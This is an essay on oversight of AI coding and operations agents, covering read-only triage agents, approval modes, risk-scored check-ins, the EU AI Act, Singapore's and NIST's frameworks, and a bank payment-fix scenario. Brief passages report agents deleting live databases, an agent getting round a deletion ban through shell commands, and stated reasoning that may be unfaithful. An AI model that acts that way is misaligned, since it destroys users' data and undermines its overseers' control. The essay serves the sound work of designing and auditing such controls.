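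One Sunday at 2:33 a.m., an alarm fired because a model's responses were stalling partway through. Within 14 minutes the agent had narrowed the cause to a production bug or a capacity-scaling problem, and the engineer replied with a one-sentence instruction. A week earlier, the agent had traced 96.5% of the errors behind another alarm to two of the isolated groups of servers that handle requests. That alarm had looked like a capacity shortage across an entire model.

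About 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, and Somarouthu writes that the rest "can be gated". The agent has read-only access to the AWS accounts. The engineer steers and approves the session and chooses the fix. After an unfamiliar incident, the agent may draft a new playbook, which engineers review as they would code.

The 96.9% figure means that read-only access barely limits this agent, because it seldom needs anything more. An agent that spent half its time changing settings would be much harder to restrict. A high share of reads does not by itself make the agent safe, since one deletion can do more damage than 10,000 reads.

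Even changes that never touch production can do harm. The system adds each stored correction to every later session, so one bad correction could mislead hundreds of investigations. At one point, the pipeline that collected corrections let in raw comments, which polluted the store.

This is the maker's account of its own tool, and two successful investigations don't show how often the agent is wrong. For a related product, DevOps Agent, AWS says that customers and partners reported up to 94% accuracy in finding root causes. Even at that rate, about one diagnosis in 17 would be wrong. A tired engineer who trusts the summary could repair the wrong thing, even if the agent has read-only access.

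Some firms already let agents propose the repair as well. At LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for controlling software releases, three agents respond to an alert by writing a fix and opening a pull request, then request a review from the on-call engineer, according to the company's *Stories from the Factory Floor*. The engineer can still stop a bad fix before it reaches customers.

Letting an agent change a live system directly is a further stage. According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure SRE Agent can temporarily use a person's permissions when its own don't allow an action, if an administrator authorizes it. This keeps a person involved, but that person's permissions may cover far more than the task needs, which was the problem in Kiro's December outage. AWS's security guidance recommends limiting roles to what the current task requires and using credentials that soon expire. An agent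 repairing the checkout, for example, would have no access to payroll, and its access to the checkout would expire by the next morning.

### Developers who set their own pace at Zup

Zup, a Brazilian technology company, let developers decide when to stop approving each step its coding agent took. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent, CodeGen, which the company built for its own teams. In approval mode, CodeGen reads files freely but asks for approval before every file edit and shell command. In autonomous mode, it works with few interruptions. Developers tended to start in approval mode and switch as they grew more confident. Zup also added a planning mode because developers wanted to check the agent's strategy before it began complex or high-stakes work.

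Pinto and colleagues consider this gradual transition critical to adoption, but give no figures for how many people switched or what happened to their code afterwards. A developer's confidence is also a poor measure of whether an agent is reliable enough for wider permissions. She may switch because she has checked 200 commands and found them sound, or because she is tired of approving them. CodeGen records every tool call, so Zup could look for a better measure, such as how often developers had to undo its edits before and after switching.

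Changes to CodeGen itself face stricter controls than the code it writes for developers. A new tool, a reworded prompt or a revised guardrail passes through automated checks in development and then in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, before reaching production. The extra stages make sense because one bad update could affect everyone who uses CodeGen, while a bad edit usually affects one branch.

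The team also learned that blocking one tool achieves little if another can do the same thing. CodeGen could get around a ban on deleting files by deleting them with a shell command. Its rule that the agent must read a file before editing it existed only in the prompt. That is tolerable when the repository holds earlier versions of the file, but the Replit incident shows the danger of relying on the same kind of rule to protect a live database.

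### How Hedwig learns when to ask

Zup's team left open whether a system could adjust supervision according to the task, the agent's past success and how easily someone could undo an action. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built a prototype to do part of this. They first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, nearly all of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only about something risky or unexpected. Their most common worries were subtle bugs getting through review (13 of 21) and losing their own understanding of the code (12).

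The sample is small, and a preference for milestones doesn't show that milestones are the safest place to stop. A planning check would catch a misguided design, but the order-deleting script in the checkout example could run between two milestones.

Hedwig first checks each proposed action against fixed rules. If a developer writes that the agent must never change files in the production settings folder, Hedwig shows her how it has interpreted the rule and, once she confirms, enforces it outside the AI model. Softer advice, such as reusing existing code where possible, goes into the prompt.

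If no fixed rule settles the matter, a statistical model called logistic regression scores the action:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is a weighted sum of 13 features, including the size of the change, its blast radius, whether it touches security and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. The weights start from the researchers' assumptions and shift after each decision she makes. A higher score means that the action looks more like those she approves. In the demonstration, the score led to one of three outcomes:

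- Above 0.90, the action ran and appeared only in the summary at the end of the session.
- Between 0.20 and 0.90, it ran, but Hedwig flagged it for her to inspect afterwards.
- Below 0.20, Hedwig stopped and asked.

The middle band is very wide. If the scores are accurate, Hedwig would run an action that the developer had only a 25% chance of approving and tell her about it later. That is reasonable for an edit on a branch, which she can undo, but not for deleting data. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that Hedwig doesn't yet account for reversibility, so for now a developer would have to use fixed rules to restrict irreversible actions.

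To test the system, the researchers trained it on invented decisions by a cautious developer and a permissive one, then had it complete two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. Claude Code did the same tasks with each developer's preferences in a written instruction file. Another AI model judged which operations needed a check-in.

| Developer | Check-ins needed | Hedwig | Claude Code with written instructions |
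|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | Asked 6 times, including all 4 | Asked twice, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | Asked 4 times | Never asked |

The two changes Claude Code failed to raise both altered how other code calls a function, and its instructions had explicitly told it to raise such changes. This again shows the weakness of a limit that exists only in text. But the comparison left out Claude Code's built-in permission prompts, which don't depend on the instruction file. It also had only one run per condition and no real developers. The results illustrate how Hedwig works but don't establish that it is safer.

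Learning from approvals could also lead an agent to check in less with people who approve by reflex, a problem that the invented developers could not reveal. Hedwig checks in less with anyone who approves at least 90% of actions. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users of Kiro's command-line version approve 97.1% of its requests. Most of them would probably count as permissive, including any who approve by reflex. Hedwig also uses information about how carefully people review changes, which might help, but the 90% threshold is based only on approvals.

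A short record proves little. Shukla and colleagues give the example of five approvals lowering the bar for later changes to a minor file. Even if all five changes were sound, the true failure rate could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Five sound changes may still be enough evidence for a file anyone can restore.

### Matching approval to risk

In these designs and several commercial products, roughly speaking, an action needs more approval the harder it is to undo, the more it could affect and the less familiar it is. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) advises teams to classify work by risk and reversibility and to allow more autonomy only as evidence for it accumulates. According to Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety*, the company's coding agent can approve non-destructive changes but by default asks before deploying or deleting. Cursor tells the classifier that approves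 its agent's actions to be more lenient when the security stakes are low.

Amazon has long sorted decisions in a similar way, into "two-way doors," which are easy to reverse, and "one-way doors," which are hard to reverse. Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, told Doerrfeld (2026), in *One engineer, 50 agents*, that optional extensions to Kiro are two-way doors and that the team wants as many as possible. The way Kiro stores memories is a one-way door because changing it becomes much harder once customers rely on it, so a change can be difficult to reverse even when restoring the old code is easy.

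Applied to four actions an agent might take at the online shop, the rule gives something like this:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Blast radius | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a log | Nothing to undo unless private data leaks | Usually small | No prompt, but no access to logs that hold secrets |
| Editing a branch | Yes, from the repository's history | Small until someone merges it | No prompt, then code review |
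| Changing the live database's schema | Sometimes | Every program that uses the changed tables | Rehearsal on a copy, then approval of the exact script |
| Deleting a live environment | Slowly, and perhaps not completely | The whole service | No standing permission, and a one-time grant if it is really necessary |

Even reading logs carries some risk, because they can contain customers' details or a prompt injection hidden by an attacker. But asking for approval before every read would interrupt an investigation like the Kiro team's hundreds of times, so it is better to limit which logs the agent can open and what it can do after reading them.

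A schema sets out a database's tables and columns, and some changes to it are much riskier than others. Adding an empty column for gift messages is usually easy to reverse. Removing the column of delivery addresses destroys the addresses, and renaming it can break every program that looks for the old name. By default, auto mode blocks changes of this kind to production databases. Before approving one, a person should see the script, the result of running it on a copy of the database, and proof that somebody has recently restored a backup.

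How much oversight an action needs can also depend on how novel it is. An agent might need to check in on its first edit in an unfamiliar repository but not on its fiftieth. Even with permissive developers, Hedwig asks before reading a file for the first time.

An agent's good record should count for much less when a mistake would be very expensive. Suppose asking an engineer to approve an action costs $2 of her time, and she stops half of the bad actions. If one branch edit in 100 is bad and costs $20 to fix, asking saves ten cents on average, which is less than it costs. If one deletion of a live environment in 1,000 is wrong and would cost $200,000, asking saves $100 on average. Asking remains worthwhile until fewer than one deletion in 50,000 is wrong, and the company would need about 150,000 deletions without a mistake to be reasonably sure of that, which is more than any company makes.

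Sorting actions this way can remove most prompts. Giri and Raina report that Kiro used to ask before 15.8% of tool calls. Amazon tested an optional feature called "Approve for me" on its own staff. In one week, fixed rules decided about 70% of actions, and an AI model reviewed the rest and passed about 2% of those to a person. People therefore had to decide on about six actions in 1,000, compared with 158 before, although the two samples came from different users. Amazon has not shown that those six were the ones that most needed human review.

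### Hidden stakes, combined steps and new models

The rule requires somebody to know the stakes in advance, and people often don't. The same deletion command is routine in a test environment and disastrous in a live one, and Alexey Grigorev's agent destroyed his website because a mistake in his setup hid the difference. Labeling live databases and tying permissions to those labels is more reliable than sorting commands by name, but someone may forget a label. An unlabeled resource should therefore count as live until a person confirms that it isn't. Similarly, if Kiro can't analyze a command well enough to check it against the user's rules, it blocks the command and has the agent rewrite it, rather than asking a person to approve it.

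Stakes also depend on how well a team can detect and reverse a mistake. Osmani argues that an agent can have more autonomy on a payment system with strong tests and a clean rollback than on automated documentation with no reliable source to check against. That is a good reason not to sort work by its title alone. But a rollback only restores the old code and can't recover money the faulty version has already sent.

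Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result. An agent might read a customer list to reproduce a bug, save part of it as test data, and push the branch to a repository that outsiders can see. Each step could pass its own check. Kiro splits a chain of shell commands and checks each part, so that permission to run tests doesn't cover a second command that sends data to an attacker. But this doesn't catch harm that builds up across separate steps. Kiro's optional sandbox offers broader protection because it blocks outgoing network access by default, whatever the agent did earlier.

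The same problem arises across agents. An engineer on Kam's team may have as many as 50 running at once, and Kam warns that without planning, an agent can produce something that suits its own task but is "not great for everyone else". If each of 50 agents may restart one server, together they can restart the whole service. A company therefore needs to limit the agents' combined actions as well as each agent's. The Kiro triage system applies such a limit in a milder case, using a shared tracker to ensure that ten agents investigating the same incident file only one ticket with the team responsible.

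Finally, an agent's record with one AI model may be weak evidence of how it will perform with the next. Somarouthu treats the model as a setting the team can change, and the lead investigator runs on the strongest one available. The playbooks and read-only access still apply after a change of model, but the evidence about how well the agent reasons may not. Hedwig stores its learned weights by repository, so a new model would apparently start with the trust the previous model had earned there.

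The design document for a small project called Rig sets the strictest rules. Whenever the model changes, every agent returns to the lowest permission level, and its earlier record doesn't count again until a person has reviewed it. The most dangerous work, such as destructive database changes and payments, always needs a person's signature, however good the agent's record.

A full reset is safe but takes a lot of work when new models arrive every few months, and developers tired of starting over might switch the checks off. For easily reversible work, a company could instead run the new model on a few hundred past tasks with known outcomes and restore the old permissions if it does at least as well. Zup's development and staging steps would suit this test. Few past tasks will have ended in disaster, though, so a good result can't justify dropping the approval requirement for actions that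 could cause one.

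## Laws and public frameworks for overseeing agents

A company that sets its own limits on agents can lift them when a deadline approaches. Public rules could make that harder, but few cover coding agents. The European Union has passed binding oversight duties, but they do not apply yet and will not cover most coding agents when they do. Singapore offers detailed but voluntary guidance. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, has published more about agents' identities and permissions than about human approval.

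### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by risk, and its oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts its name on it, and others fall on the deployer, the organization that uses it.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, deals with design. A provider must build a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

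- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behavior
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

Stopping in a safe state matters for agents that change live systems. If someone stops an agent halfway through converting a database, some tables may be in the new format and others in the old. A designer has to plan for that, perhaps by making the whole conversion take effect at once or not at all.

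Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each action. Assigning someone to watch an agent, with the power to stop it, might satisfy Article 14. The Act is stricter about AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Legislators chose not to extend this rule to other systems.

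Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of the Act's mention of automation bias, a concept from psychology. Providers must enable awareness of the bias, and a warning in the manual might be enough. The paper's published version concludes that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. This criticism fits coding agents well, since employers mostly decide how many changes a reviewer has to read in a day. Awareness may not achieve much either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who had heard of incidents involving agents were more likely to approve some actions without close review.

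*Article 26*, in the same European Commission edition, sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. An engineer who understands the checkout code has competence but lacks authority if her manager can merge changes over her objection. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think that following the instructions could create a serious risk. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial law, but they must still appoint competent overseers.

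### When the duties apply, and to which agents

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment passed that year, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same dates for the deployer's duties.

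Most coding agents will remain outside the high-risk class even then, because the class depends mainly on what a system is for. The Act lists uses such as judging whether someone qualifies for a loan, but not writing software. A bank's credit-scoring system is high-risk, so people must be able to oversee its decisions about borrowers. An agent doesn't become high-risk by writing part of that system, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to review the agent's pull requests.

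The employment category covers AI intended to allocate tasks according to people's individual behavior, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. An agent that assigns bug reports according to how quickly and accurately each engineer has worked would probably be high-risk, even if it runs on the same model as the company's ordinary coding agent. If the vendor sold the agent only for writing software, the company could become its provider by changing its purpose, and would then take on the provider's design duties as well. An AI tool that graded engineers on their token use might also be high-risk.

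Agents that help run infrastructure may also count as high-risk. The EU AI Act covers AI that serves as a safety component in supplying water or electricity, but the amendment narrowed that term. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and AI used only for purposes like optimization or convenience doesn't count. An agent that adjusts a water company's control software to keep pressure within safe limits could therefore qualify, but one that adjusts it only to save electricity would not. Choosing an open-source agent would not avoid the duties, because the exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to high-risk ones, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

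### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore wrote its framework specifically for agents. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as the first in the world to give enterprises a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. Compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

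The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026 by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has four parts: limiting risk in advance, making people accountable, adding technical controls, and preparing users for their responsibilities.

To limit risk, a company first judges how much damage an agent could do and how likely that is. The damage depends partly on what data the agent can reach and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Mistakes become more likely as the agent gets more autonomy, harder tasks and more contact with outside systems. The company then gives the agent only the tools and data it needs. In a revised version of its framework, published on May 20, IMDA recommends enforcing these limits in the system rather than only stating them in a prompt. The deletion of Jason Lemkin's database illustrates the difference.

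The revision draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and includes case studies. In one, Dayos, which automates office work, scored every type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments.

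Dayos scales approval to risk, but its lowest tier shows how easily a company can misjudge that risk. It treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can change it back but can't retrieve the files the impostor has copied.

The part on accountability divides responsibility within a company. Leaders decide which uses to permit, product teams build and test the agents, security teams set basic protections, and users follow the policies. Every agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. As a rule of thumb, people should not give an agent broader permissions than their own. That rule would not have prevented the Cost Explorer outage, because Kiro's permissions were no broader than its operator's.

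### Approval checkpoints and checks on the approvers

IMDA considers it impractical for people to oversee everything agents do at scale, so it asks companies to choose checkpoints. It suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as payments and permanent deletions. Unusual behavior should also trigger a request for approval, for example when an agent opens a database unrelated to its job. Users can add their own limits, such as a maximum price for purchases.

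An approval request should be short and easy to understand. For a complex plan, letting the person edit it may be more useful than offering only a yes or no. In the May version, IMDA adds that the request should make the risk clear, and that for high-risk actions a company can require a written justification before someone approves or rejects.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, puts some of this into practice. It reads files without asking, but by default it asks before editing them, running shell commands or reaching the network. Permission to edit lasts for one session, while permission for a shell command can last indefinitely within a project, although CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command looks suspicious. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, for example by noting that a long backup command will not modify the original database.

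Such a note helps a person who can't read the command. But if the agent has misunderstood the command, its explanation may well contain the same mistake. IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. A safer request would include facts about the command's effects that other software has checked.

In January, IMDA advised companies to audit regularly whether human oversight still worked, but did not explain how. The May version of its guidance suggests measuring how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. Few rejections may indicate rubber-stamping, and very quick decisions may indicate fatigue. Companies can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

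These measures are a useful start, but they can't distinguish good judgment from bad. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 20 and one who rejects 20 at random both have an override rate of 2%, though the second would catch fewer than one dangerous request on average. Response times have a similar weakness, and a reviewer who knows she is being timed can wait a minute before clicking. Planted test requests, like those in Anthropic's experiment with testers, would show which reviewer catches the dangerous ones.

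The May version also recommends denying an agent's action by default if supervisors are unreachable or no approval policy covers the action. That default is right for a payment or a deletion, but less obviously right when an agent is trying to cut off an intruder at 3 a.m., so a company should decide in advance which protective actions an agent may take alone.

The technical part of the framework recommends testing agents before deployment, releasing them gradually and monitoring them afterwards. Singapore's GovTech, which builds digital services for the government, did this with coding agents. From October 2025 it offered them only to its own employees, for less critical systems, and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to other agencies, with contractors to follow. Drawing on lessons from the first phase, it also lets users opt for a sandbox, an isolated environment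 where agents can run some commands without asking each time. This is meant to reduce the load on the people who approve commands.

Users need training in how agents fail and in the skills they may lose by using agents. IMDA notes that people who vibe code may lack the expertise to judge whether generated code is robust. By that standard, the woman who built the healthcare platform could not be the only person overseeing her agents' code, however carefully she tested it.

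### What NIST has published on agents

NIST started later and has moved more slowly on approval. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that NIST began the initiative in February to work on how agents identify themselves, connect with other systems and stay secure. The law firm Pillsbury describes listening sessions that NIST planned with banks, hospitals and schools.

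NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity center, consists largely of questions, such as how a company should identify its agents and which existing standards it could adapt. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* describes a demonstration project that would follow the paper. One possible topic for the project is how to control the range of an agent's actions, from those that need human approval to those it takes alone. The plan includes approval as one of several settings, without advice on when to use it.

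A NIST post argues that companies can already give agents credentials that work only with the systems they are meant for. A second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), followed on October 27. Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI*, a commentary on the first post, advises companies to save human approval for rare, high-impact steps, because asking about every action creates "a pop-up farm". It also mentions a reader's objection that knowing who an agent is doesn't settle whether it may take a particular action.

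NIST's most practical advice on agents is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which it wrote with the security agencies NSA and CISA and released in October. The document sets out ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence" here is only a new official name for AI, which a September executive order told federal agencies to use, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

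The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they may also apply to companies that deploy them. The agencies advise limiting an agent's access, building ways to stop it quickly, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. These preparations are meant to contain agents without relying on someone to approve individual actions. The agencies also want organizations to define and score near misses, meaning events that could easily have become incidents. A company could count dangerous commands that a reviewer happened to catch as near misses, and learn from them before one gets through.

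On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce their harm, open for comment until December 18. NIST is also adapting its main catalog of security controls to AI and plans versions for single agents and for groups of agents. By October 20, it had posted an outline for predictive AI but apparently no draft for agents.

That catalog already includes controls for reviewing and approving changes to an organization's systems, with an optional one that requires two people to authorize a change. It predates coding agents that can operate a person's account, as Manji's did. A version for agents could usefully specify whether an AI reviewer may count as one of the two. NIST does not appear to have published a rule yet on which agent actions a person must approve, or on how to tell whether the approver is paying attention.

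### A payment fix on a Friday evening

Suppose a bank with offices in Frankfurt, Singapore and New York uses an agent to maintain its payment software. On a Friday evening, the agent reports that when a transfer times out, the automatic retry can send the money twice. It proposes an 18-line fix and asks to release it before the weekend.

In Frankfurt, the AI Act would not require anyone to approve the change, even after December 2027, because maintaining payment code is not a high-risk use. But the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025, requires them to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their systems. Its detailed rules require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request and implement it, a form of separation of duties. The engineer who gave the agent the task therefore can't be the only approver.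 The same rules allow the bank to review and approve emergency changes afterwards, if it has suitable safeguards.

In Singapore, the bank would have good reason to treat the release as a checkpoint, because the stakes are high and money sent by mistake may be impossible to recover. IMDA lets the bank choose the approver but expects that person to have the expertise to judge the change. Its case studies describe more cautious approaches. Dayos would not let the agent deploy to production, and at OCBC, a Singapore bank, agents only help draft reports on the sources of customers' wealth, and people must check and approve those reports.

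In New York, NIST's guidance would help the bank give the agent credentials to propose a change but not to release it. If the agent released the fix against its instructions, NIST, NSA and CISA would probably class that as a control incident.

| Framework | Who must approve | On what evidence | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nobody, unless the agent is high-risk | For a high-risk agent, enough to understand its limits and interpret its output | No deadline |
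| Singapore's framework | A qualified person the bank chooses (voluntary) | A short request that makes the risk clear, perhaps with a written justification | No deadline, but no answer means no |
| NIST's work on agents | Not specified | Not specified for approvals | No deadline |

The bank has to set the time limit itself, and the decision depends on what could go wrong in the meantime. Suppose the fault would duplicate 40 of the weekend's 200,000 transfers, while a bad fix could duplicate all of them. Releasing the fix unreviewed would then reduce the expected number of duplicates only if the chance of it duplicating every transfer were below 40 in 200,000, or one in 5,000. Few banks could know whether the risk from an agent's payment code is that low.

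Instead of releasing the fix or doing nothing, an engineer on call could switch off automatic retries within minutes, so that transfers that time out wait until someone has checked them. Some customers would be paid late, but nobody would be paid twice. The review could then wait until Monday. If switching off retries would stop salaries from arriving, the bank would have a better case for calling in reviewers that evening.

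A sensible rule for this bank would require approval from an engineer who knows the payment system and did not assign the task, and from someone else with authority over releases. They should see the exact version they are approving, a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and the results of replaying a past day's transfers on a copy of the system. They also need a plan for withdrawing the fix and recovering any money it sends by mistake. The bank should run at least the replay with its own tools, so that if the agent has misunderstood the fault, its mistake can't affect all the evidence. If either approver can't be reached, the bank should keep the retries off and delay the fix.

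### Green's objection: oversight can legitimize flawed systems

Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, would doubt that naming two approvers makes the payment system safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that they share two flaws. First, people generally can't do the oversight the policies expect, because they defer to an algorithm's bad advice or override its good advice. Second, the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems and for vendors and agencies to avoid responsibility for the harm. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute, similarly says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

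The risk is that a company with coding agents could use a required human signature to justify giving an agent access it should never have had. An executive might let an agent change payment code because "a person approves everything", although nobody has checked which mistakes that person catches.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it doesn't rely on human oversight alone. High-risk systems must also meet requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management, and Article 14, which requires human oversight, is aimed particularly at the risks that remain. Singapore's framework likewise starts by restricting what an agent can do. Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people often can't escape, whereas a company suffers some of the harm from its own outages. The evidence that people oversee badly is much stronger for rapid permission prompts than for code review, where reviewers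 have more time and catch real bugs.

These replies weaken the objection but don't answer its most practical part. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that justification. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to intervene, and Article 26 requires that they be competent, but neither requires a company to measure how many errors they catch. IMDA comes closer because it wants companies to audit oversight, but its measures can't show whether people are catching the right things.

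A private company could adopt the rest of Green's idea without public approval. Before giving an agent access to payment code, the bank could plant known faults in old changes and see how many its reviewers find. If they find only three in ten, their approval is a poor reason to grant the access, and the bank should rely on narrower permissions and better tests instead.

### Elish's objection: the nearest person takes the blame

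In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. The term compares the operator, who takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions they had little practice handling. They made serious errors, which became the focus of much of the public account. Elish argued that this focus neglected how automation had shaped the situation, including the pilots' lack of practice, which was also Bainbridge's concern.

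The Friday approver could easily end up in the same position. Suppose she has 12 other requests waiting and approves the fix at 6:15, and the fix duplicates thousands of transfers. The record shows her name and the time, but it may not show who gave the agent access to payment code, who cut the team that used to share the reviews, or who told her to clear the queue before going home. Amazon's description of the Cost Explorer outage as "user error" similarly didn't identify who set up the permissions, which may have been someone other than the user.

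Somebody has to answer for a change, because an approver who bears no responsibility has less reason to read it. The testers who missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had nothing to lose. An engineer who approves a payment change without opening it has done something wrong, whatever her workload. But the law doesn't place the whole burden on her. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to give its overseers authority and support, and Singapore's IMDA assigns responsibilities to leaders and security teams as well as users.

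But Article 26 also lets the deployer organize its own resources and does not define how much support is necessary. A bank could therefore name one well-trained engineer as overseer, send her more changes than anyone could read, and claim to have complied. Blame should depend on what each person could control. The approver can answer for what she was shown and had time to check, the manager for the approver's workload, and whoever configured the agent for what it could do.

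To make that possible, the bank would have to record more than her click. It should keep what the request displayed, how many other requests were waiting, and who had granted the agent its permissions. It should also record refusals and what happened to the people who made them. An engineer who is formally allowed to refuse, but whose manager complained the last time she did, doesn't have the authority that Article 26 describes.
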